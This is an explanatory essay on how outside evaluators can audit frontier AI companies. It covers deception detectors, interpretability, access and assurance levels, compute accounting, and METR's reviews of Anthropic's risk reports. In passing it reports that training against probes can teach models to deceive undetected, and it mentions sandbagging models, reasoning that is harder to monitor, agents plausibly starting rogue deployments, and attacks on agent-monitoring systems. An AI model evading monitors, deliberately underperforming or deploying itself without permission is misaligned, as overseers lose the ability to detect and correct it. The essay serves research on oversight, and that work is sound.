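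These detectors did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. In one setting, where models changed their answers because the user seemed to have harmful intentions, two of the detectors did no better than chance. Extra training data often made performance on new lies slightly worse. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may partly have learned to recognise signs that someone had told the model to lie, which would not help with a model that lies for another reason.

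A drop from 0.99 to 0.67 greatly reduces what an auditor can conclude when the detector raises no alarm. Suppose the detector's suspicion scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for lies and one for honest replies, and the auditor sets the alarm so that 5% of honest replies trigger it. Suppose also that the auditor initially considers a lie and an honest reply equally likely. At 0.99, the detector catches 95% of lies, so the auditor can be 95% confident that a reply that triggers no alarm is honest. At 0.67, it catches only about 15% of lies, and that confidence falls to 53%.

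These exchange rates can't be applied directly to a frontier model, because the classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs and fewer than 60 artificial neurons. The reasons behind the results are more likely to apply to larger models. A model's outputs show its averages, but they don't show when an answer has been replaced with a plausible substitute. The language models are more realistic, but probes given only the text of the replies scored 0.78 on one and 0.91 on another, so a rule about access based on one model might not suit another.

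Much of the evidence on auditing also comes from a single model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Goyal and colleagues used it as one of their four models, UK AISI built both of its sandbagging models from it, and *AuditBench* used it for its main results. Researchers use open models because these experiments require every level of access. Developers could run the same experiments on their own models and publish the curves.

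### Interpretability as evidence

Interpretability is the study of how a model's internal calculations produce its behaviour. Casper and colleagues hoped it would eventually let auditors rule out some failures, but two leading teams have since moved away from pursuing the complete understanding this would probably require. Anthropic's team long aimed to fully describe a network's mechanisms and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 18 months (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, according to Smith and colleagues in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

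One reason for the change at Anthropic is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already uses monitors based on translated activations, but its team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

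Some researchers are more hopeful about understanding whole networks. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that most individual neurons are understandable, even in very large models, and that the field misread early evidence to the contrary. If he is right, auditors might eventually be able to survey a model's contents instead of searching for one suspected problem at a time.

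At present, finding a problem inside a model is much stronger evidence than finding none. In *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment but says that failure to do so "tells us little". An auditor can check a positive finding by other means, as Anthropic's researchers did when they traced the Russian replies to faulty data. A negative finding may only mean that the auditor looked for the wrong thing or that the tools don't work well on that case. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledged that most techniques struggled with large models doing long tasks in complex environments.

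The Hugging Face incident involved a task of that kind. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's own report.

A developer can also make a detector useless by training against it. If training penalises a model whenever a probe signals deception, the model may learn to avoid triggering the probe while still deceiving. Taylor and colleagues cite research showing that such training can defeat white-box detectors, and they banned it in their game. Auditors should therefore report whether the developer used the same detector in training, and outside auditors have some reason to keep their detectors private.

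### Theft, trade secrets and ways round them

Developers have serious reasons to limit access. Anyone who copies the weights has the model and can remove most of its safeguards with a little further training. Less obvious disclosures can also harm developers, since researchers have used a model's word probabilities to work out details of its size and architecture. Charnock and colleagues add that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only version to launch a cyberattack, and that an honest one who works for several companies might carry know-how between them. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time.

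The risk of theft is a strong argument against giving evaluators a copy of the weights, but most tests can be run without one. With the de facto white-box access that Casper and colleagues describe, the developer keeps the model on its own machines and the evaluator runs attacks, probes and further training through a controlled connection. The evaluator loses some independence, because the developer may be able to watch the tests and the evaluator has to trust that the machines are running the right model. Secure hardware might help the evaluator verify which model is running.

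Such connections are difficult to design because some combinations of harmless-looking data would let an evaluator reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest letting the developer object to a particular request and having someone adjudicate. They also describe giving evaluators complete access to a mock model, where they can develop their tests, and then having them submit those tests to run on the real one.

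Evaluators can also work in a secure room at the developer's offices. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear facilities, has more than 300 on-site inspectors. In AI, Apollo Research has announced a pilot with OpenAI towards placing evaluators inside the company (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026, *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*). Other industries limit leaks with temporary accounts, logs of every file opened and confidentiality agreements. Evaluators will still remember trade secrets they have seen, as employees do. Casper and colleagues think employees may be the greater risk, because AI companies regularly try to recruit one another's researchers.

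Given these remedies, there is little reason to refuse all access to internals and more reason to match access to the stakes. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access would suit a significant increase in ability, and white-box access would be for the largest advances or when the release decision depends on the result. Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that access should also depend on the auditor's question.

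Each level also comes with more information than the last about how the company built and tested the model. The procedure claim depends on this information.

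## Company records and levels of assurance

Suppose two companies have identical models and the same release rule, which requires a set of hacking tests before launch. One company ran the tests before launching, and the other ran them a month after. Testing the models or studying their internals would give the same results for both companies, so those results have a likelihood ratio of 1 for the claim that a company followed its rule. An auditor has to learn from records and people when each company ran the tests.

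Studying one model does little to verify the completeness claim either. The model might contain a clue that a more dangerous one exists, for instance if the company trained it on the other model's answers, but finding no clue would be only weak evidence that no such model exists.

Even a true claim that a company followed its procedures has limited value. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes compliance reviews, which check whether a company follows its own safety framework, from adequacy reviews, which assess whether the framework is good enough to control the risks. A company can pass a compliance review by following rules that are too weak.

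### True findings that mislead

Brundage and colleagues describe four ways in which an auditor can be right about one system and wrong about the company:

- The auditor examines the wrong system. A company may run research models, previews for partners, versions for particular customers and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The best-known product may also be the best controlled.
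- The company changes the configuration. The same model can behave differently with new instructions, filters, tools or memory.
- Safe parts form an unsafe whole. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still help with them when software links many of its actions together in a long task.
- The front door is strong and internal security is weak. The public product may have good logins, usage limits and monitoring while the machines that store the weights are exposed to thieves, who could run the model without those protections. At least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

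A changed configuration is easy to illustrate with numbers. Suppose an auditor sends 10,000 harmful requests to a company's chatbot. A filter blocks 95% of them, and the model refuses 96% of those that reach it. The share that succeeds is

0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002

or 20 requests out of 10,000. The auditor correctly reports a failure rate of 0.2%. A month later, a large customer complains that the filter blocks legitimate chemistry questions, and the company switches it off for that customer's staff. The weights are exactly the same as before, so comparing them would reveal nothing. But if the model refuses the same share of the requests that the filter used to block, 4% of harmful requests from these users now succeed, which is 20 times the reported rate.

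Nobody has lied, and the report still describes the tested set-up accurately, but an auditor who could read the company's change log would see that the set-up has since changed. Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings list the conditions they depend on, such as the model version and safety settings, and that they expire or be reviewed again when those conditions change.

### Four kinds of record

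Homewood and colleagues sort the information available to a reviewer into structural, procedural, operational and technical sources.

Structural records, such as organisation charts, board minutes and managers' signed statements, describe how a company intends to govern itself. An auditor can use them to find out who had the authority to stop a launch, but a company can write a policy and ignore it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company that had risk registers and written policies for handling incidents, but left known flaws unpatched, which attackers exploited in a 2017 data breach. An auditor can also check whether the safety framework has ever stopped or changed a launch. If it hasn't, it may have little influence on what the company does.

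Procedural records cover the steps staff are supposed to follow and the paperwork they produce, such as internal reports and approval emails. They help an auditor judge whether a safeguard is well designed. They are weaker evidence that it works, because staff can approve a test report without reading it. Employees who expect auditors to read their messages may also move sensitive discussions to channels that aren't recorded.

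Operational sources show what people do in practice. An auditor can interview staff, sit in on meetings, read message threads or follow a task from start to finish. Gomez and colleagues report that, in the case of the 737 MAX, Boeing had documented procedures, but that audits of its operations found staff systematically failed to follow them. A company can stage a demonstration by choosing its most careful team, so it is better for the auditor to pick a past release and ask the people involved to retrace what they did.

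Technical records include test results, system logs, code histories and the models themselves. Computers produce many of these automatically, which makes them harder for one employee to fake than an email. They can still be incomplete for innocent reasons. Gomez and colleagues wrote a hypothetical audit finding in which a company deleted important conversation data under its normal retention policy before anyone investigated an incident.

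### Checking one record against another

Any one of these records could be wrong, but it is difficult to make several wrong in the same way. To check the procedure claim, an auditor could compare when the hacking tests finished, when the approval email was sent and when the model went live. A digital fingerprint of the weights file, a short code that changes if the file does, would show whether the company launched the same weights it tested. The minutes might record an unresolved objection. The auditor could then ask the testers whether they had finished when the approval went out.

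Checking compliance is harder if the company's rule is vague. Homewood and colleagues suggest translating each commitment into controls, which are specific measures that a reviewer can mark as present or absent. Their example lists five controls for keeping a safety case accurate after launch, including two named staff members who monitor it and a quarterly review of threats. Reviewers then test a random selection. This makes the answers clearer, but a company could hold every quarterly review on time without learning anything from them.

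Random sampling works well for detecting carelessness. Suppose a company skipped its required tests for 10% of its model updates. An auditor who checks ten updates has a 65% chance of finding at least one violation (1 − 0.9^10), and one who checks 29 has a 95% chance. But suppose the company skipped the tests for only one update in 200, because it expected that version to fail. A sample of 29 would include the violation only 14.5% of the time. Auditors should therefore also deliberately select the riskiest updates. Neither method can find an update that is missing from the company's list.

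### Finding what the company left out

Employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have not raised with senior managers. Homewood and colleagues mention fear of retaliation, confidentiality agreements and high pay as reasons employees may keep quiet, and warn that a whole group may stay silent if everyone in it gains from a launch or a higher company valuation. Private interviews and anonymous surveys can help, but only if staff believe they really are private.

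Suppose 50 of a company's 2,000 employees know about a hidden model, and each has a one-in-four chance of admitting it to an auditor. If the auditor interviews 20 employees at random, they have a 40% chance of meeting someone who knows, but only a 12% chance of hearing about the model. Interviews that reveal no hidden model are therefore weak evidence for the completeness claim. The auditor would do better to interview people who would have to know, such as those who schedule work on the company's chips.

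Whistleblowers approach the auditor, so the auditor does not have to guess whom to ask. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for reporting concerns, and bounties for people who reveal undisclosed computing. Legal protection also affects whether people come forward. A bounty may attract mistaken or invented reports, so auditors should treat each report as a lead and check it against other records. A lack of reports is reassuring only if staff know about the channel and trust it.

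Compute accounting depends less on people's willingness to talk. It compares the computing a company's chips did, or could have done, with the uses the company declares. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the declared uses should ideally add up to 100% of the total. Suppose the chips could have performed at most 10^26 operations in three months, and the auditor has verified uses that account for 9.5 × 10^25. The remaining 5 × 10^24 operations are too few for the company to have hidden a training run of 10^25 operations on those chips in that period.

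Honest declarations may not match the chips' actual work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a company might declare a run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A dishonest company could use an allowance for this difference to hide other training. If it declares 4 × 10^25 operations, a 50% allowance adds 2 × 10^25, enough for two secret runs of 10^25.

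The declared uses can also be false. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) gives the example of a developer that claims to use 80% of a data centre for running finished models and 20% for training, when it is using the whole data centre for one large training run. A developer could also describe the stages of one run as several unrelated runs. An auditor can test such declarations by repeating a sample of the work or measuring the data centre's electricity use.

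*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for recognising training from the rhythm it creates in a data centre's power use. When the operator did not try to hide training, the method detected at least 96% of simulated runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Of eight ways to disguise training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated the detector. The strongest version escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

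A day without an alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of at least 0.999 / 0.13, or about 7.7, in favour of the company's declaration. An auditor who had given the declaration a 50% chance of being true would raise that to about 88%. Real data centres may be messier than simulated ones, so the true ratio could be lower.

None of this covers chips that the company fails to list. Auditors looking for unlisted chips have an advantage over those looking for hidden models, because chip makers, cloud providers and electricity suppliers keep their own records. These records may help less if a company spreads its training across many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) notes that recent methods have made this more feasible, while oversight proposals often assume that advanced training needs large, detectable clusters.

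Compute accounting can limit the size of a hidden training run, but it cannot establish the completeness claim, because some dangerous models, such as one stripped of its safeguards, need very little computing to make, and an employee could carry weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. It can also expose poor management, since a company that cannot explain its computing use may not know what its staff are doing.

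Brundage and colleagues think AI auditors, like financial auditors, should draw a negative conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason. Otherwise, a company with something to hide could do better by refusing than by cooperating.

### Four assurance levels

Auditors in other industries often say whether they are giving "limited" or "reasonable" assurance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor examines and how much they take on trust.

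| | AAL-1: limited | AAL-2: moderate | AAL-3: high | AAL-4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | A few weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Several versions of the model, its written reasoning and word scores; a few internal documents; managers' statements | Grey-box access; samples of logs; computing records; safety cases; interviews across teams | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Also tamper-evident logs throughout the company, several independent audit teams and inspections at short notice |
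| Can detect | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Careless practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked test results | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs, if compute accounting is good enough | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs |
| Cannot detect | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; undisclosed systems; intentional concealment | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties; tampered hardware | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
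| Still taken on trust | Most of what the company says | The sample is representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The designers foresaw the methods of evasion and the cryptography is sound |
| Estimated cost | $300,000–$600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
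| Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | Possible now, with early pilots done | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain, and the dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 assume that significant investment starts soon. AAL-1 and AAL-2 are mainly for finding mistakes, while AAL-3 and AAL-4 are also meant to catch deliberate deception. AAL-4 depends heavily on hardware and cryptographic tools.

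The levels help much more with some of the test claims than with others:

- Capability: an AAL-1 audit can refute the claim but supports it only weakly. AAL-2 adds a search for deliberate underperformance, and AAL-3 adds detailed study of the model's internals. Moving to AAL-4 helps less, because its extra measures mainly guard against a dishonest company. An honest company and its auditors could all fail to discover an ability.
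- Identity: at AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's word. At AAL-2, the auditor compares the statistical patterns in the answers of the tested and deployed models. AAL-3 adds continuous monitoring, and AAL-4 adds evidence from the hardware.
- Procedure: AAL-1 may reveal that a company's documents contradict one another. AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor can confirm, for a particular release, that staff followed the rule. At AAL-3, auditors review major decisions as the company makes them.
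- Completeness: AAL-1 and AAL-2 offer little support, because neither can detect undisclosed training runs. AAL-3 can support a narrower claim, that there was no hidden run above an agreed size, and AAL-4 lowers that size.

So in January 2026, the only level that was ready gave almost no help with completeness.

### Access is not the same as assurance

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, for evaluating one model's dangerous abilities. Each level sets out what access evaluators have to the model, what information they receive and how long they have. At AL1, they get the model's standing instructions, a list of topics excluded from its training data and the company's statements about its own tests. Such a statement can be very brief, as when OpenAI confirmed to METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. At AL3, evaluators would see the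 full internal reports and transcripts, so they could check how the company reached its conclusions.

AL1 and AL2 allow at least 20 working days, much longer than evaluators usually get, and AL3 allows more. Charnock and colleagues argue that model access, information and time can't replace one another. An evaluator with black-box access may not find a hidden trigger for bad behaviour even with the full training data, and extra documents are of little use to someone with no time to read them.

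AL3 and AAL-3 have similar names but measure different things. An evaluator with AL3 access might know one model very well but have no right to ask about the company's other models, whereas an AAL-3 auditor can examine all of them. Charnock and colleagues based the AL scale on public information about past evaluations, so it may not reflect private arrangements. They also reported that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed models.

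Internal auditors, who usually work for the company but report to its board, can see sensitive records with less risk of leaks. Gomez and colleagues say that even internal auditors should offer only limited assurance if they cannot get the technical records they need. Gomez and colleagues also accept that outsiders may see internal audit as a company assessing itself, and Brundage and colleagues do not count it as independent.

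### Which evidence bears the weight

A level describes the audit as a whole, but a reader may also want to know which pieces of evidence the conclusion depends on. A safety case can show this because it breaks the conclusion down into smaller claims. Suppose a company argues that its model is safe to release because it cannot carry out a serious cyberattack. For the argument to work, the tests must have brought out the model's full abilities, the company must have recorded the results honestly, and the tested model must be the one it will serve. If an auditor gives these claims probabilities of 90%, 95% and 95%, and they are independent, the probability that all three hold is

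0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

Now suppose the auditor learns that nobody compared the tested model with the served one, and lowers the last probability to 50%. The total falls to 43%. Even perfect hacking tests and perfect records could not raise the total above 50%, so the auditor should compare the models next.

The company might add a second argument, that its safeguards would stop users from launching an attack even if the model were capable of one. If each argument has an independent 20% chance of failing, both fail 4% of the time. But if both rely on the same test log, a false log could make both fail. The safety case shows that both arguments depend on the log, so the auditor can check it first.

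Company records matter more as models improve. Gomez and colleagues note that arguments that a model is unable to do harm have justified the focus on testing models, and that the limits of this focus become clear as models gain more dangerous abilities. A developer whose model could carry out an attack has to argue instead that its safeguards, monitoring and security keep the model safe, and much of the evidence for those is in the company's records.

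The company usually writes its own safety case, so it may leave out a risk. Auditors check most or all of the case at AAL-2 and every important part at AAL-3, but checking each step in an argument may not reveal that one is missing. A case for one release also does not cover the company's other models. Brundage and colleagues call for research into safety cases for whole companies.

### How much the levels are worth

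Nobody has measured how often an audit at each level would catch a company that broke its rules. Brundage and colleagues based the levels on their own judgement and on comparisons with fields such as financial auditing and arms control, and they call them "preliminary sketches". Without detection rates, readers cannot convert "moderate assurance" into a likelihood ratio. A pass at AAL-2 would be weaker evidence of compliance if more rule-breakers could get one, and the description of the level does not specify how many could.

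Kimpson and colleagues could report detection rates because they knew which of their simulated data centres were training models. Auditors could measure their own detection rates if a willing company planted false records or hid a harmless model for them to find, much as researchers do in auditing games. Brundage and colleagues recommend having independent teams try to fool the monitoring tools and having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. If the two auditors agree, the method is probably consistent, but both could have missed the same thing.

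Financial auditing shows that outsiders can review highly sensitive records under professional rules. But auditors failed at Enron and Wirecard, which Brundage and colleagues cite as examples of what happens when auditors depend on a few large clients for most of their income. Only a small number of companies build the most advanced AI models, so their auditors could easily become dependent in the same way.

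Brundage and colleagues still have good practical reasons to introduce levels now. An insurer writing an ordinary policy needs less certainty than two governments checking a treaty, and a single standard would be too costly for the insurer or too weak for the governments. Readers can also see from a stated level what the auditor did not check. For now, Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones, and they want to use pilot results to guide later choices.

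These reasons support using the levels to describe an audit's scope and effort, but not treating "high assurance" as a probability, which many readers may be tempted to do. An audit report should therefore list its untested assumptions next to the level so that readers can judge them.

Auditors may soon have more chances to try this. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, says that the heads of frontier AI companies have committed to giving independent evaluators much the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees have. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that these evaluations cover companies' training, deployment and oversight practices as well as their models. With that access, evaluators could attempt much of an AAL-2 audit and record how often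 a company's documents differ from what its staff and systems do.

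## Evaluators inside companies and redacted reports

An evaluator who works inside a company can read records that the public will never see. Everyone else has to rely on the evaluator's report, which the company may have had the right to edit. Private evidence reaches the public in four steps, and at each step readers have to accept something they can't check.

| Step | What happens | What readers have to trust |
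|---|---|---|
| Access agreement | The company and the evaluator settle what the evaluator may see, for how long, and who may change the report | The company has not put the most damaging material out of scope |
| Private review | The evaluator reads documents, interviews staff and sometimes runs tests | The company handed over what it promised, and the evaluator understood it |
| Redaction | The company removes information it wants to keep private | The missing material would not reverse the conclusion |
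| Published conclusion | The evaluator states what the evidence supports | The evaluator did not soften the wording to stay on good terms with the company |

The terms can vary a lot, even between the same company and evaluator. METR, which investigated the Hugging Face incident, has reviewed Anthropic's safety reports several times since October 2025, under agreements that gave Anthropic different powers over the text.

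### The first reviews

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) concerns "sabotage risk", the danger that a model acting on its own would contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had argued that this risk was very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. According to the review, Anthropic supplied drafts of its report both with and without redactions. A reviewer with both can judge what the public version leaves out.

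METR asked for more non-public evidence and received it, partly in writing and partly in conversation. Both organisations then revised their documents several times, so readers saw Anthropic's argument only after METR's questions had shaped it. METR (2025) notes in its summary that Anthropic also wanted the conclusion to cover future models within a stated scope. METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have held up against a developer that tried to game the review.

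In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It saw the unredacted text and thought the report generally represented its evidence clearly. Anthropic's report had two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March. METR published a review of each, with an appendix on how the two reviews differed, so readers can see how its assessment changed.

### Four companies and a silent exit

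Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR also assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk that AI agents inside these companies start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning, and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

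Because the exercise covered whole companies, it came closer to supporting the completeness claim than a test of one product could. Readers still have to trust that each company handed over its most capable model.

The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR calls this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, under which it had to submit certain reports for approval. As a courtesy, METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, and it made minor edits in response to their comments. The companies still controlled which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and any of them could leave the exercise without public notice until it approved that information for release.

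The companies' right to withdraw quietly limits what readers can infer from the published report. If a fifth company had joined, received a damning private report and withdrawn, the published report would look the same as if that company had never taken part. If every company with bad results withdrew, readers would see only good results, whatever the state of the industry. The four companies that stayed accepted a fairly worrying conclusion, so the right to withdraw did not keep all the bad news out of the report.

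METR says that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that this led it to offer the silent exit and to set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. It also says that it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out those claims favours the companies if METR did not apply the same standard to flattering ones.

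### A missing answer counted as a no

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its evidence included an internal survey of how staff used Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) reported that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Someone who read only Anthropic's summary of the survey would have had little chance of noticing this.

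The miscount probably made little difference. METR had larger objections to the survey, including its sample size, its framing and the lack of detail in the answer choices. METR's earlier research had also found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to questions like these. In its argument, Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

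METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. A headline saying that METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk is very low would be accurate, but it would leave out METR's finding that Anthropic's report had not shown this.

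METR explains in an updated version of the review that the report had no specific redactions for it to comment on. But the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR did not review whether omitting this evidence was appropriate.

### Who could edit the text

In September 2026, METR (2026) published a preliminary assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. Most of the evidence came from Anthropic, which supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted a summary for the model's system card, which Anthropic could edit, and METR approved the final text.

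Anthropic had even more power over a review that METR published in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic commented and kept all their conclusions.

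A veto matters even if the company never uses it, because readers of this review cannot know whether Anthropic would have allowed a harsher one.

METR staff have also tested companies' defences directly. METR's *Updates* lists a three-week attack on some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents (published in March) and a similar exercise at OpenAI with a Redwood Research employee (published in October). Both found new weaknesses. Findings like these require less trust in the evaluator's judgement than a verdict about overall risk, because the company's engineers can check them by trying the same attack.

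### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 12 August 2026, METR began a larger project at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's AI research. METR finished on 29 October and published the results a week later as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly used to analyse data.

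*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR describing its access to Anthropic's internal data as unprecedented. The data included measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each area, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

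The assessment also used the dates when models became available to most Anthropic employees, including models the company never released. Outsiders otherwise lack this kind of direct information about internal systems when they judge the completeness claim. The dates cover only the models that Anthropic chose to tell METR about.

Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

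The published part of the case relies mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny and Brinsa report these estimates of how much faster the index has risen since October 2025:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
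| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers only uncertainty about each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions about how task difficulty varies. METR said most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A sceptic with only the published figures could therefore defend an estimate of 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration. METR's confidence in a figure near 2 came partly from evidence it could not show.

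Internal models noticeably change the estimate. The newer ones make it less plausible that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise continued at the old rate. As Mowshowitz points out, someone who looked only at public models could still argue for that explanation.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI contributed 0.8 of the increase and other factors 0.2. Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. In informal polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence. Preparing an experiment 12 times faster does not shorten the time it takes to run.

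AP (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That summary is fair, but it omits that the result is restricted to well-specified tasks, where progress is easiest to measure. It is less clear how far the improvement extends to open-ended research.

Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

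### Two versions of the August risk report

During the same project, METR read a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and compared it with the public one. According to Brinsa, the public version said AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low. It added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

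METR used figures in the private report to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 for one of Anthropic's leading indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

| Audience | Information | What it could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The public in August | The public wording | The factor is below 2, and possibly far below |
| METR during its review | Both versions, the underlying figures and interviews with staff | The factor is close to 2 and may be above it |
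| The public from 5 November | METR's account of the comparison | The August wording was too confident, though readers cannot check the 1.97 for themselves |

A reader in August who knew only that the factor was between 1 and 2 might reasonably have guessed 1.5. The public wording would have been the same whether the factor was 1.3 or 1.97, so readers could not tell from it whether the pace had increased modestly or almost doubled.

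The public sentence also left out Anthropic's doubts. The private version described a figure above 2 as plausible. Suppose, to use an invented number, that Anthropic gave a 60% chance that the true figure was below its estimate. Because the estimate was so close to 2, most of the remaining 40% would be for figures above 2. Anthropic would then have made a firm public statement while privately giving it perhaps a one in three chance of being wrong.

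In Anthropic's defence, the public sentence matched its central estimate, and the company thought the true figure was probably lower. A short public report also cannot include every qualification, but adding that the factor might be above 2 would have taken only a few words. Protecting trade secrets is a weak reason for leaving this out, because Anthropic had already disclosed that the factor was below 2, and the qualification would hardly have helped competitors speed up their own research.

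In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public report didn't see that opinion until November. Brinsa argues that such delays become more serious when models help build their successors, because a company could move on to the next generation before outsiders learn about the last one.

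The comparison required access to both versions. An evaluator inside a company is well placed to check whether the company's public statements match its private ones, since that mostly takes careful reading. It is much harder to determine whether the private estimate is right, and METR and Anthropic were both uncertain about that.

### What a redaction statement can and cannot do

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from both November reports. But METR was allowed to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any of METR's findings depended significantly on the removed information. The longer report also included a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss.

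A redaction statement partly solves the problem that Ronald Dye identified, that a company's silence may only mean it has nothing to report. Readers know that the missing evidence exists and that a named evaluator has seen it, and they have some idea of how much the conclusion depends on it. A company that removes a lot has to accept a public note saying so, which gives it a reason to remove less.

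METR's redaction statement in the Hugging Face report allowed readers to treat the published evidence as nearly the whole case, but with its statement in the November assessment, they had to assume that most of the case was missing. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that it published only the arguments it was allowed to make, and that a stronger case exists. That may well be true, but the redaction statement does not establish it. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

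Redactions leave readers almost no way to check some conclusions. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would keep progress from accelerating further, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. According to Brinsa, METR said that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

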